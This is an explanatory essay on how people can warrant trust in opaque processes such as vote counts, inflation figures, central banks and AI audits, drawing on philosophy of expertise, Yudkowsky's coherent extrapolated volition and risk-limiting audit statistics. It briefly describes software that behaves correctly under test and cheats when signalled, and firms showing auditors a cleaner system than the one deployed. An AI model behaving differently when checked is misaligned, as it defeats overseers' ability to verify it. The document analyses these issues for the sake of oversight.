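# How publics come to trust opaque expert processes, from election audits to central banks

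## The problem of trusting a calculation that few people can check

An opaque expert process is a procedure whose result matters to the public but which most people lack the skill, time or access to check. Examples include machine vote counts, official inflation figures, interest-rate decisions and tests of AI systems. People still have to accept or reject the results. Public debate often confuses the question of whether the process is reliable and honest with the question of whether people believe it is.

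Suppose a voter hears that machines have counted four million ballots and that her candidate has lost. She has not seen the ballots, and she could not understand the machines' software even if she had it. The election office will assure her that the count is accurate, but an office that had botched or rigged the count would very likely say the same. A laboratory certificate helps a little, though it covers a sample machine that engineers examined long before election day. She would have much better grounds for believing the result if members of her own party had watched officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand, because that check would have had a good chance of exposing a wrong count.

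The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled on a similar problem after two voters challenged the electronic voting machines used in the 2005 federal election. The interior ministry argued that tampering was possible in theory but hardly conceivable in practice. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, replied that a person with brief training could swap a machine's memory chip in under five minutes. The court held that every citizen must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. Neither official approval of a sample machine nor publication of the source code could replace that check, because only specialists can evaluate them. A paper record that voters see before casting their votes would be enough. The judges nevertheless let the election result stand.

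Hardly any other institution could meet that standard. Citizens need special knowledge to verify an inflation rate, but nobody proposes to stop publishing inflation rates for that reason. For most opaque processes, the public needs some other reason to trust the result.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A process is trustworthy if it is reliable and honest, whether or not anyone trusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude toward a person or thing, and trustworthiness as a property of that person or thing. Either can exist without the other, so there are four combinations. A doctor who has a long run of correct diagnoses and whose patients keep coming back is both trusted and trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives examples of the other three in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* Investors, many of them professionals, trusted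 the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, although he was not trustworthy. Some British and German parents distrusted and refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, although it was sound and measles was the greater danger to their children. Sensible savers avoid a bank that makes too many mistakes and cannot answer simple questions, so that bank is neither trusted nor trustworthy.

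The doctor's patients may trust him for different reasons. Some may come back because he is usually right, others because he has an attractive waiting room. Only the first group would leave if his diagnoses got worse. Trust is warranted when people hold it for reasons that would probably be absent if the process were unreliable or dishonest. The second group's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the doctor stays good.

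This definition is close to the one Jacovi, Miller and colleagues gave for trust in AI models in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They call trust warranted if it would change when the model's real ability changed. Their example is a polished interface. A large budget tends to buy both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together. But if someone damaged the model and left the interface alone, a user who trusted the model because of its interface would notice nothing. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that a person's trust can match a system's reliability without being caused by it. Philosophers sometimes use "warranted" more loosely, for any trust that rests on good evidence, even when the trusted person turns out to be a cheat. The word "probably" in the definition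 above leaves some room for this, since good reasons sometimes mislead.

To apply the definition, a voter compares how likely she would be to see this evidence if the count were right with how likely she would be to see it if the count were wrong. Suppose the election office vouches for 99 percent of correct counts and 95 percent of wrong ones. Its assurance then multiplies the odds that the count is right by 99/95, or about 1.04, which barely changes them. If a hand check always confirms a correct winner and confirms a wrong one at most 5 percent of the time, its confirmation multiplies the odds by at least 20.

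A voter still has to believe, usually on other people's word, that the hand check took place as described. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues distinguish trust that comes from seeing how a decision was reached from trust that comes from outward signs, such as test results or an expert's opinion. Most people have only the outward signs of an opaque process, and those signs are only as reliable as the testing behind them. To decide whether to trust the machine, the voter therefore has to decide whether to trust whoever examined it. In a lecture that the University of Cambridge hosts, O'Neill doubts that the old puzzle of who guards the guardians has a complete answer, and she adds that people do not need trust where they have proof.

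Some electronic voting systems let each voter confirm mathematically that the count includes her vote. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026), which proposes a scheme without cryptography, cites research in which experts feared that the public would see mathematically verifiable systems as one more black box, and thought it unacceptable to tell voters to "just trust the math". These are experts' guesses about voters, but even if they are wrong, a voter who cannot follow the proof has to take someone's word for it.

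### Four institutions

Election audits check who won. Scanners add up the votes, but anyone who can alter the software or any official who handles the ballots could falsify the total, and honest mistakes can also make it wrong. Where voters mark paper, ordinary people from rival parties can read the ballots again. A risk-limiting audit (RLA) is a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots that guarantees a minimum chance of correcting a wrong reported winner. Its risk limit is the largest chance that it will fail to do so. Georgia began a record 20 such audits after the November 2026 elections. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) showed randomly picked state employees rolling 20 ten-sided dice to produce a random number for the audits. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reported a hand count of over a million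 ballots.

Statistical agencies turn surveys and administrative records into figures for unemployment, prices, output and population. A government that wants a more favorable figure can pressure or replace the agency's head, and staff can skew a method or delay a release. Outside economists can check the published figures against one another and against private data. They generally cannot redo the full calculation, because agencies promise to keep households' and firms' responses confidential, which encourages honest answers.

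A central bank forecasts inflation and economic activity and then sets an interest rate. The rate is a judgment, so there is no correct figure to check it against when it is set. Politicians may press for cheap credit before an election, and the bank's own officials may favor the financial industry or a policy they like. The public can compare the bank's results with its mandate, the goal set for it by law. Economists distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose an objective, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose only how to pursue an objective set by others. A bank with only instrument independence is easier to hold to account because someone else has defined success. Even so, the public must wait years to judge a decision, and the effects of a severe oil shock can look much like those of a policy mistake.

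Algorithm audits examine software that scores people for loans or jobs and, increasingly, large AI models. The company that built the system may show the auditor a version with fewer faults than the one it sells, or choose the test data, and an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Applicants see only their own results. The usual remedy is a third-party audit, carried out by a body that neither built nor runs the system and is not controlled by those who do. That body can normally inspect the system's inner workings only if the company agrees or is legally required to give it access.

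### Coherent extrapolated volition

A value target is what an AI's builders design it to pursue or serve, including any procedure for working that out. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed one for a machine far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, distrusted every plan to write a short list of moral principles into such a machine. He thought the people who wrote the list would get some of it wrong, and everyone would be stuck with their errors.

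In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but leaves him without the diamond. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, which he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everybody: the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. "Coherent" restricts the AI to matters on which these improved wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people would never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and stay out of the second. Strength of feeling counts as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled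 preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a firm one held by 10 percent.

Programmers would write the starting procedure for working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky calls this procedure the initial dynamic. One of its first tasks would be to determine which procedure humanity would prefer and, if the answer differed, to replace itself. The programmers' version therefore only has to be good enough to begin with, though Yudkowsky concedes that different starting procedures might lead to different final results. His 2004 essay contains no technical design. Arbital advises against CEV for anyone's first attempt at a machine smarter than people and treats it as a goal that rival parties might agree on beforehand for a later one.

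Two of the essay's design goals make CEV a problem of public trust. The first is to avoid hijacking humanity's future. Yudkowsky writes that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The second is to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the initial dynamic.

Yudkowsky argues for the second goal by removing names. Someone called Dennis thinks he ought to own the world. Nobody else would advise a programmer to listen to Dennis, and others would see anyone else who wants the world for himself the same way. Once the names are removed, the remaining advice is to count everyone. Yudkowsky then applies the argument to programmers he regards as enemies, imagining an al-Qaeda team that is nonetheless careful and afraid of its own errors. He would urge them to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and they would urge him to do the same, so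 each side has a reason to follow its own advice. He says he does not know whether real projects this cautious would still find something to fight about.

### Fairness that outsiders cannot see

Imagine a government that would gladly accept an AI aimed at the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of every living person, weighted equally. A company in another country announces that it is building one. The government cannot inspect the code, or can inspect it but cannot tell whether some choice deep in the procedure favors the company's owners. Let *p* be the probability, given the government's evidence, that the AI's target does favor them. Let *L* be what the government would lose in that case, and *c* what it would lose by stopping the project through force or sabotage. If stopping the project would avert the first loss, the government has a motive to fight whenever *p* × *L* is greater than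 *c*. If *L* is a hundred times *c*, a probability just over 1 percent is enough.

That inequality doesn't include the builders' real intentions, which matter only so far as they change what outsiders can observe. A perfectly fair project therefore gives the government the same motive to fight as a rigged one with the same press releases. A fair design removes that motive only if outsiders can tell that it is fair. Good publicity could also lower *p*, but it would work just as well for the rigged project, preventing a fight while letting dishonest builders control the future.

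In his essay, Yudkowsky worries about error and insists that nobody should set such an AI irrevocably in motion on blind faith. But the project itself controls all of his safeguards: the programmers' own verification, perhaps a "Last Judge" whom they appoint, and dice for the arbitrary settings. Arbital goes slightly further and mentions setting up commitments and checks and balances now, so that whoever builds the AI later is still working on CEV, but it does not describe what those checks would examine.

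It is also unclear what a certificate of fairness would certify. In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader objects that one could weight people equally, or by their present influence, or include the dead or future generations, and that none of these is obviously the natural choice. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation a project needs, so they might fight a CEV that they knew to be equal. The reply on the page is that "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone who could object. I find the comment hard to dismiss, and it limits what verification can do, because an examiner could show that a procedure follows a stated rule without showing that the rule is fair.

 

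The same page also describes a variant in which the AI, after working out everyone's CEV, would work out a second one for the project's contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed. This second CEV could approve or reject the first, and is meant to guard against a cruel majority. The variant departs from the 2004 principle that programmers get no larger vote, and an outsider could not tell from the name "CEV" alone which version the code contained.

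### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical results and philosophical arguments establish what follows if certain conditions hold. The guarantee of a risk-limiting audit, for instance, depends on the chain of custody, a record that no theorem can supply, showing that the evidence was not lost, added to or altered. Operating records, such as the results of past audits, show how often a check has found the kinds of error it can find. A long clean record is good evidence against accidents but weaker evidence against fraud because, as O'Neill points out, untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness to succeed.

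Historical data from many countries can show whether inflation was lower over decades where central banks had more independence. They can't easily show that independence was the cause, because a public that hates inflation may produce both the independent bank and the low inflation. Case histories are better for identifying causes, since they can trace who put pressure on a statistician and which safeguard held. They are poor evidence of how common such pressure is, because people write more about scandals than about statisticians who did honest work without incident.

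Polls can show how many people trust a profession without showing how truthful its members are. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90 percent of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent trusted journalists. Reports from insiders also suggest that public belief can differ from accuracy. Most of the US election officials surveyed for *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button* (2026) doubted that mistakes with election technology could change a final count, yet a majority agreed that such mistakes confuse the public.

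Survey experiments can show what causes belief to change, because researchers randomly assign who receives which message. But a message that reassures people equally well about an honest count and a rigged one will still look successful in such a study. To learn whether the trust is warranted, researchers would have to measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose for AI models. Researchers can do this with software in a laboratory but cannot realistically do it with a national election.

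## Philosophical arguments about when to trust experts

People accept official inflation rates even though hardly anyone has seen the price records or could judge them. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this kind of trust can be rational, and that insisting on one's own judgment is sometimes irrational. His view conflicts with Immanuel Kant's advice to avoid error by thinking for oneself.

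### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig thinks a layman can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it, if an expert has good evidence and the layman has good reasons to believe that the expert does. He thinks this is true even if the layman could never do the research himself and would not understand it if someone showed it to him. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

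Scientists, like laymen, rely on other people's expertise for most of what they use. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of photons produced a rare type of particle. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then went through millions of photographs and picked out 300,000 interesting events, of which 47 were the kind they wanted. According to one of the physicists, many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

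Hardwig also made a stranger claim, that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. They show only that the expert knows what she is talking about. Ben Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), replied that one can accept everything Hardwig says about dependence without accepting this. Almassi seems right, because if an expert is more likely to assert something when it is true than when it is false, her assertion is evidence for it in the ordinary sense.

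Hardwig allows the layman to refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. Most disputes over vote counts and official statistics are about these suspicions. Hardwig shows that deference can be rational, but a citizen still has to work out which officials deserve it.

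### Choosing between rival experts

Hardwig called the layman's reliance on experts blind. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), thought it need not be. He imagines someone in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener may reasonably believe the stranger until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. He has learned nothing new about the traffic, but what he has learned about the speaker is enough to change what he should believe.

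Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records. For example, a pensioner might use all five to judge between the national statistics office, which reports that prices have risen by 3 percent a year for the past ten years, and a well-known private economist, who says the true figure is 7 percent.

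A layperson could judge a dispute between a statistics office's economist and a critic by listening to their arguments. Most of their claims will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. She doesn't know, for example, whether the office is right to treat part of a phone's higher price as payment for a better camera. She can still notice that the economist answers every point the critic raises while the critic never answers the economist's. Goldman regards this as a real but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. An office that was faking its figures would presumably also send someone who argues well. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth delivery, since a well-coached witness can have that without knowing much.

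Next, the pensioner finds that nine other economists agree with the critic. Goldman shows with a little probability theory that this may be worth nothing. Let *H* be the claim that inflation was 7 percent, *X* the event that the critic believes *H*, and *Y* the event that a colleague believes it too. Learning both *X* and *Y* multiplies the odds in favor of *H* by

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

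The fraction containing *Y* on its left-hand side is the colleague's contribution. If he believes whatever the critic believes, like a guru's disciple, the numerator and denominator are both 1 and he contributes nothing. The fraction is also 1 if he follows the critic only 40 percent of the time, as long as he does so equally often whether the critic is right or wrong.

Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose an economist endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. Ten independent endorsements multiply them by more than a million, but one endorsement and nine copies of it still multiply them by only 4. A colleague who is only partly independent can also add evidence, if he checks another economist's reasoning for mistakes and would have objected had he found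 one. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have so often learned from the same few others.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to newcomers who have mastered what those experts believe. So if a whole profession is mistaken, its credentials, like its agreement, will reflect the mistake. Credentials are also limited in the pensioner's case, where a doctorate in statistics shows that the office's economist can calculate inflation correctly, but not that a minister has left her free to do so.

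Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions but only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies did. A reader therefore learns little from one more company study that avoids an unfavorable conclusion. If 95 percent of company studies come out that way, a reader who gave the drug a 50 percent chance of being good can move to 53 percent at most. The companies' studies may still be right, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. The pensioner finds interests on both sides, because the office belongs to a government that would like inflation to be low and the critic sells a newsletter to people who fear that it is high.

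Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because esoteric claims sometimes become easy to check later. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Inflation is harder to check because the true rate never becomes directly visible. But the two economists' figures are far enough apart for the pensioner to check them roughly at home. Ten years of 3 percent inflation raise prices by about a third, while ten years of 7 percent almost double them, so if she has kept some old grocery receipts, she can see which figure is closer. Her shopping differs from the national average, so this would not settle a dispute between 3 and 4 percent.

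An election gives the public less evidence to judge by. People can't learn who really won just by waiting, so an election office's record of correct counts is only as reliable as the checks on those counts.

### Signals of expertise

Goldman's novice needs information that may be hard to get. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), argued that a citizen with a high-school education and a web browser can usually find enough. She asks the citizen to judge four things:

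- Expertise. Anderson ranks people from laypersons, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field. The weight of their testimony rises steeply once they regularly publish research on the subject.
- Honesty. Conflicts of interest, faked data, selective statistics and repeated misrepresentation of opponents all count against a person.
- Epistemic responsibility, by which she means answering to other researchers. People fail this if they avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it.
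- Consensus. Surveys of the literature, surveys of experts and statements by national academies show whether the trustworthy experts agree. Until they do, the citizen should suspend judgment.

The citizen can judge some of this without understanding the science. In one of Anderson's examples, a man says there are no fossils of animals partway between one species and another. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, with the nostrils moving gradually to the top of the head. The man repeats his claim. A citizen doesn't need to know whether the paleontologist is right to see that he hasn't answered her.

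Anderson's method depends on signals of expertise being harder to produce for people who lack it. Her own case study, climate science, includes an attempt to fake those signals. The Oregon Petition against the scientific consensus on global warming claimed 31,072 signatures, and its organizers distributed it with a report formatted to look like a paper from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a false volume number and publication date. *Scientific American* later sampled 30 of the signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. The forgery failed because anyone could look up the real journal and the signatories' publications. Where nobody keeps such independent records, outsiders can't tell a good forgery from genuine evidence of expertise.

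People also have to judge the signals impartially, and Anderson reports evidence that many do not. In one experiment, researchers showed people the photograph and impressive credentials of a supposed climate scientist. When he called global warming a high risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23 percent of those who favored hierarchy and individualism. When he called it a low risk, 51 percent of the first group and 86 percent of the second accepted him.

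Her criteria work better for an open science than for a government office. Climate researchers in many countries can collect their own data and can advance their careers by correcting each other. A statistical agency may be the only body that holds the survey responses behind its figures, so outside experts who endorse the figures are partly repeating what the agency told them.

### Well-placed trust

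Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else. An institution can contribute to this only by being honest, competent and reliable and by giving people good evidence that it is. O'Neill has argued for years that rebuilding trust, which politicians and executives often say they want to do, is the wrong goal. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls it "misconceived", along with the popular beliefs that trust has collapsed and that people should have more of it.

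The contrast is plain in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing note by O'Neill and James Bardrick, head of the bank Citi in the UK. Bardrick agrees that a bank has to earn trust, but he also writes: "A set of desired reputations with our key stakeholders is our ultimate goal." For O'Neill, a good reputation would be worth having only if it were accurate.

In the same note she objects that transparency merely puts material in the public domain, where it is often not "accessible, intelligible, or assessable" to people with little time or knowledge. These are separate requirements. A voting machine's source code on a public website is accessible, but most voters can't understand it. A press release saying the machines were 99.9 percent accurate is accessible and intelligible, but a reader can't assess whether it is true. A hand count in front of observers from every party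 meets all three requirements for the people in the room.

Institutions often fail this standard while obeying every disclosure rule. O'Neill's example is the consent form that a hospital patient signs without understanding it. The form protects the hospital from lawsuits, but a short, honest explanation would give the patient more reason to trust the doctor. She observes that audits are meant both to make managers behave and to help outsiders decide whom to trust, and that evidence suited to one purpose may not suit the other. She also rejects "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", meaning real scrutiny for insiders and reassurance for everyone else.

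O'Neill's account of the polls on trust has changed. In 2009 she said that trust had declined over decades of stricter accountability, and she took this as a sign that stricter accountability was the wrong remedy. By 2017 she was saying that polls showed little change in trust. Her main argument doesn't depend on either account.

### The case against transparency

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill warned that transparency can make people less honest. For example, a head teacher who expects a pupil's parents to read a reference will write something bland. C. Thi Nguyen develops this warning in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), which considers experts who must justify themselves to the general public. Some of their reasons make sense only to people with the same training, so they may hide those reasons and invent others for public use. Or they may stop acting on those reasons,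 which deceives nobody but leads to worse decisions for the public.

A statistician who has handled food prices for twenty years may want to leave out one supermarket's figures because they look wrong to her, and she may well be right. If she must give a reason that any newspaper reader would accept, she may keep the bad figures in. But a corrupt statistician who wanted a lower inflation rate would also say that the figures looked wrong, and it is hard for outsiders to tell expert intuition from a dishonest excuse. In a talk for the SRI Seminar Series, Nguyen argued that trust and transparency are both necessary but in "essential tension", so societies can only find compromises between them.

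Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), uses the case of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be open, transparent, sincere or even honest. He worries that many people have a false picture of science. Someone who believes that real scientists never argue over how to present a graph, and never let their values influence a choice of method, will mistake normal practice for misconduct. Openness could then destroy trust in sound results. *Lying increases trust in science* even concludes that lying is currently the best way to raise public trust, though the remedy it proposes is to teach people that science is fallible.

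Several philosophers have replied to John. Joshua Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* (2021), calls his position paternalist and rejects it. Carrie Figdor, in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), argues that science journalism exposes weaknesses in it. Alfred Moore, in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018), recalls a 1961 survey in which 90 percent of doctors said they would not tell patients they had cancer. Some feared how patients would react but had no evidence for those fears. Experts who conceal things for the public's own good rely on a similar guess. According to *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* (2025), the philosopher Kristen Intemann argues that objections like John's are grounds for qualifying the demand for transparency but not for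 giving it up.

John's critics can also object to concealment without relying on a moral premise. If scientists publish whatever raises trust and hold back whatever lowers it, the public's trust is unwarranted even when the science is good, like that of the patients who choose a doctor for his waiting room. But John has a point about distrust. The logs of honest and crooked election offices both contain many small errors, so finding a few should hardly change anyone's mind. A voter who takes each one as proof of fraud is drawing the wrong conclusion from accurate information. An office could reduce this problem by publishing the usual error rate beforehand.

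### When auditing becomes a ritual

Most people cannot use raw disclosures, so an obvious alternative is to have professionals examine them. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied Britain's large-scale use of this approach. His *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) describes an explosion of auditing from the early 1980s, as financial audits inspired audits of hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment. Auditors often can't observe the quality of teaching or medicine directly, so they examine the organization's system for monitoring it. The organization responds by producing the forms and records they need. It can then pass every year without anyone having looked at what happens to pupils or patients.

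*In checking, we trust*, Vernon Bogdanor's review of Power's book, reports Power's conclusion that the audit explosion was unlikely to produce more transparency or more democracy. Power still saw a need for auditing, and wrote in The Independent that without strict outside checks there are strong tendencies toward fraud and waste. He objected that a narrow kind of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he responds to criticisms of his thesis. To the charge that he had not explained how the effects of auditing persist, he answers with a model of how audit trails shape the organizations that keep them.

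### Publishing evidence and publishing deliberation

Some of these objections to transparency apply only to publishing deliberation, meaning the meetings, emails and drafts through which people reach a decision. Nguyen's argument applies mainly to deliberation. People may discuss things differently if they know that outsiders will read the discussion, and economists have looked for this effect in transcripts of central bank meetings. Evidence that already exists is less susceptible to this effect. In an election audit, for example, voters have marked their ballots before any auditor arrives, and officials cannot alter the ballots to look better without committing fraud.

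Publication can also distort evidence when the people producing it know it will be public. Schools that expect to be ranked in a league table teach to the test. Statistical agencies promise confidentiality for a similar reason, though they could let a few outsiders inspect individual records under the same rules as their staff.

John's worry about misunderstanding applies equally to evidence and deliberation, since people can misread an error log as easily as an email. O'Neill's demand that the material be intelligible and assessable also applies equally to both. These are arguments for explaining what one publishes. Power's criticism concerns evidence that an organization prepares for its inspectors, and the natural answer is to let inspectors choose what to look at, preferably at random and without warning.

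The case for keeping deliberation private is therefore strongest where the public has another way to check the result. An election board could keep its internal emails private with little harm if rival parties can count the ballots. A central bank has nothing like ballots for outsiders to count, so if it also keeps its reasoning private, the public has little basis for judging its decisions until the results come in.

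### A test for any signal

The definition of warranted trust and Goldman's formula both give ordinary people a reason to ask whether a certificate, an expert panel or a live video of a vote count would look different if the process were rigged.

Someone judging whether evidence shows that an election was honest needs to consider specifically who might have cheated and how. Suppose the worry is that someone altered the scanners' software before election day. A live video of the scanners at work would look the same whether or not this had happened, so it can't address that worry, although it might deter a clerk from stuffing a ballot box. A hand check of random ballots by the losing candidate's observers is much better evidence, because they want to find a problem and whoever altered the software has no control over what they see.

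The same question applies to silence. A lack of complaints about a count is meaningful evidence if the losing party had people in the room who were free to speak, but it is worth very little if officials kept them out. The question also applies when a second signal is added to a first. A panel of professors who endorse an audit after reading its summary would probably have endorsed a dishonest summary too. Their agreement would count for more if they had drawn and read some of the ballots themselves.

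She should then ask the question again with "mistaken" in place of "rigged", because the answers can differ. Running the ballots through the same scanners twice may catch a paper jam, but it will repeat any software fault, whether or not someone planted it.

An outsider often won't know how a signal would look if things had gone wrong, but she can at least ask whether it has ever been negative. Financial auditors, for example, sometimes refuse to approve a company's accounts. An inspector who has approved everything for twenty years may have had excellent clients, or he may not have been checking properly. One way to find out is to plant errors that he should catch.

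## The statistical theory of risk-limiting audits

In 2012 the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner introduced the idea of an evidence-based election, in which officials must find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they have done so. Assurances about certified equipment do not count as such evidence. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Appel and Stark (2020) describe what usually counts: paper ballots that voters have checked, evidence that nobody tampered with the ballots afterwards, and a hand check of the machines' results against the paper.

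A certificate isn't enough because nobody can be sure that the machines run the certified software on election day. Before each election, officials must load new candidates and contests onto every machine, usually from a memory card or USB stick, which can also carry malicious software to a machine that has never been online. Certified software also has bugs. Appel and Stark expect 100 to 1,000 per million lines of code, and a voting machine's operating system alone can have tens of millions of lines. The machines may still count very accurately. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, the scanners' totals agreed with a hand recount to within 0.01 percent, but people know this only because of the recount.

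### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006) called the property that makes such a check possible "software independence". A voting system is software-independent if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Such a system may still contain many unnoticed faults, as long as someone who checks can find out that the wrong candidate won.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, tests a voting system by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all of its software. With a paperless touchscreen, the attacker can steal the election undetected, because the only record of the votes is the one the software wrote. With a scanner, the ballots that voters marked are still available to check. Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system", and applies the same test to electronic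 poll books, which list who has voted. If they leave no paper record, nobody can check whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters.

Some officials would rather test a few machines on election day by casting practice votes. Rivest points out that an accomplice among the real voters could secretly signal to malicious software that the election is real, and the software could work correctly whenever it received no signal.

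Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if people can also correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. Paper ballots allow this because officials can count them by hand. But a system can meet either definition even if nobody checks the paper, so voters still need someone to check it.

### How a ballot-polling audit works

A full hand count would settle who won, but at great expense. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a cheaper method that needs only the ballots and the reported result. Auditors draw ballots at random and read them until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot.

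Suppose officials report that Alice beat Bob by 60 percent to 40, and that the risk limit is 5 percent. They first prepare a ballot manifest, a list of every box and the number of ballots in it. A public random number then picks, say, the 57th ballot in box 2. Auditors find it, read it, put it back and go on to the next random pick. They also keep a running number, *T*, which starts at 1 and changes as follows:

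- For each Alice ballot, they multiply *T* by her reported share divided by 0.5, which is 1.2.
- For each Bob ballot, they multiply *T* by his reported share divided by 0.5, which is 0.8.
- A ballot for neither candidate leaves *T* unchanged.
- If *T* reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20, they stop and confirm Alice's win.

If the first ten ballots include seven for Alice and three for Bob, *T* is about 1.8, so the auditors continue. Once they have read 90 ballots for Alice and 60 for Bob, *T* is 20.5 and they can stop. If the 150 ballots had split evenly, *T* would have been about 0.05. The auditors could then keep drawing or count every ballot, which they may do at any point without increasing the risk. If a full count shows that Bob won, it replaces the reported result.

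Each multiplier compares how likely a ballot is if the reported result is accurate with how likely it is if the race was really a tie. For an Alice ballot, those chances are 60 percent and 50 percent. *T* is therefore how many times more likely the whole sample is under the reported result than under a tie. Goldman used the same kind of ratio to work out how much evidence a second expert's agreement adds.

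With more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate running number for each pair of a reported winner and a reported loser, and they stop only when every number has reached 20. They can use the same sample for every pair and don't need to adjust for running several tests at once. If any reported winner really lost to a reported loser, that pair's number has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, so the chance that every number reaches 20 is also at most 5 percent.

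### Why the risk limit holds

The method relies on a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. His proof is complicated, but *ALPHA* (Stark 2022) gives a short, four-step proof that uses a 1939 result called Ville's inequality.

Suppose Alice did not really win. Let *θ* be her true share of the ballots cast for either her or Bob, so *θ* is at most 1/2. Let *p* be her reported share, which is more than 1/2, and let *α* be the risk limit.

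1. The next ballot for either candidate multiplies *T*, on average, by *θ* × *p*/0.5 + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *p*)/0.5. If the race was a tie, this equals *p* + (1 − *p*), which is exactly 1. If Alice lost, it is less than 1, because the larger multiplier comes up less often.
2. Now think of *T* as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each ballot. Every bet is fair or unfavorable. She plans to quit as soon as she has 1/*α* dollars, and after *n* ballots at the latest. No rule for quitting can turn such bets into a profit, so on average she goes home with at most one dollar.
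3. Let *q* be the chance that she reaches 1/*α* dollars within *n* ballots. If she does, she goes home with at least that much, and if she does not, she still never has less than zero. Her average is therefore at least *q* × 1/*α*.
4. This average cannot be more than one dollar, so *q* is at most *α*. The same is true however large *n* is, so the chance that *T* ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*.

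A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 dollars, which is the stopping point for an audit with a 5 percent risk limit. So if Alice's reported win is wrong, auditors have at least a 95 percent chance of counting every ballot and finding the mistake.

Step 2 covers every possible stopping point, so auditors can check *T* after each ballot and stop when they like. Doing this with an ordinary statistical test would be a serious mistake, because each extra look increases the chance of a fluke.

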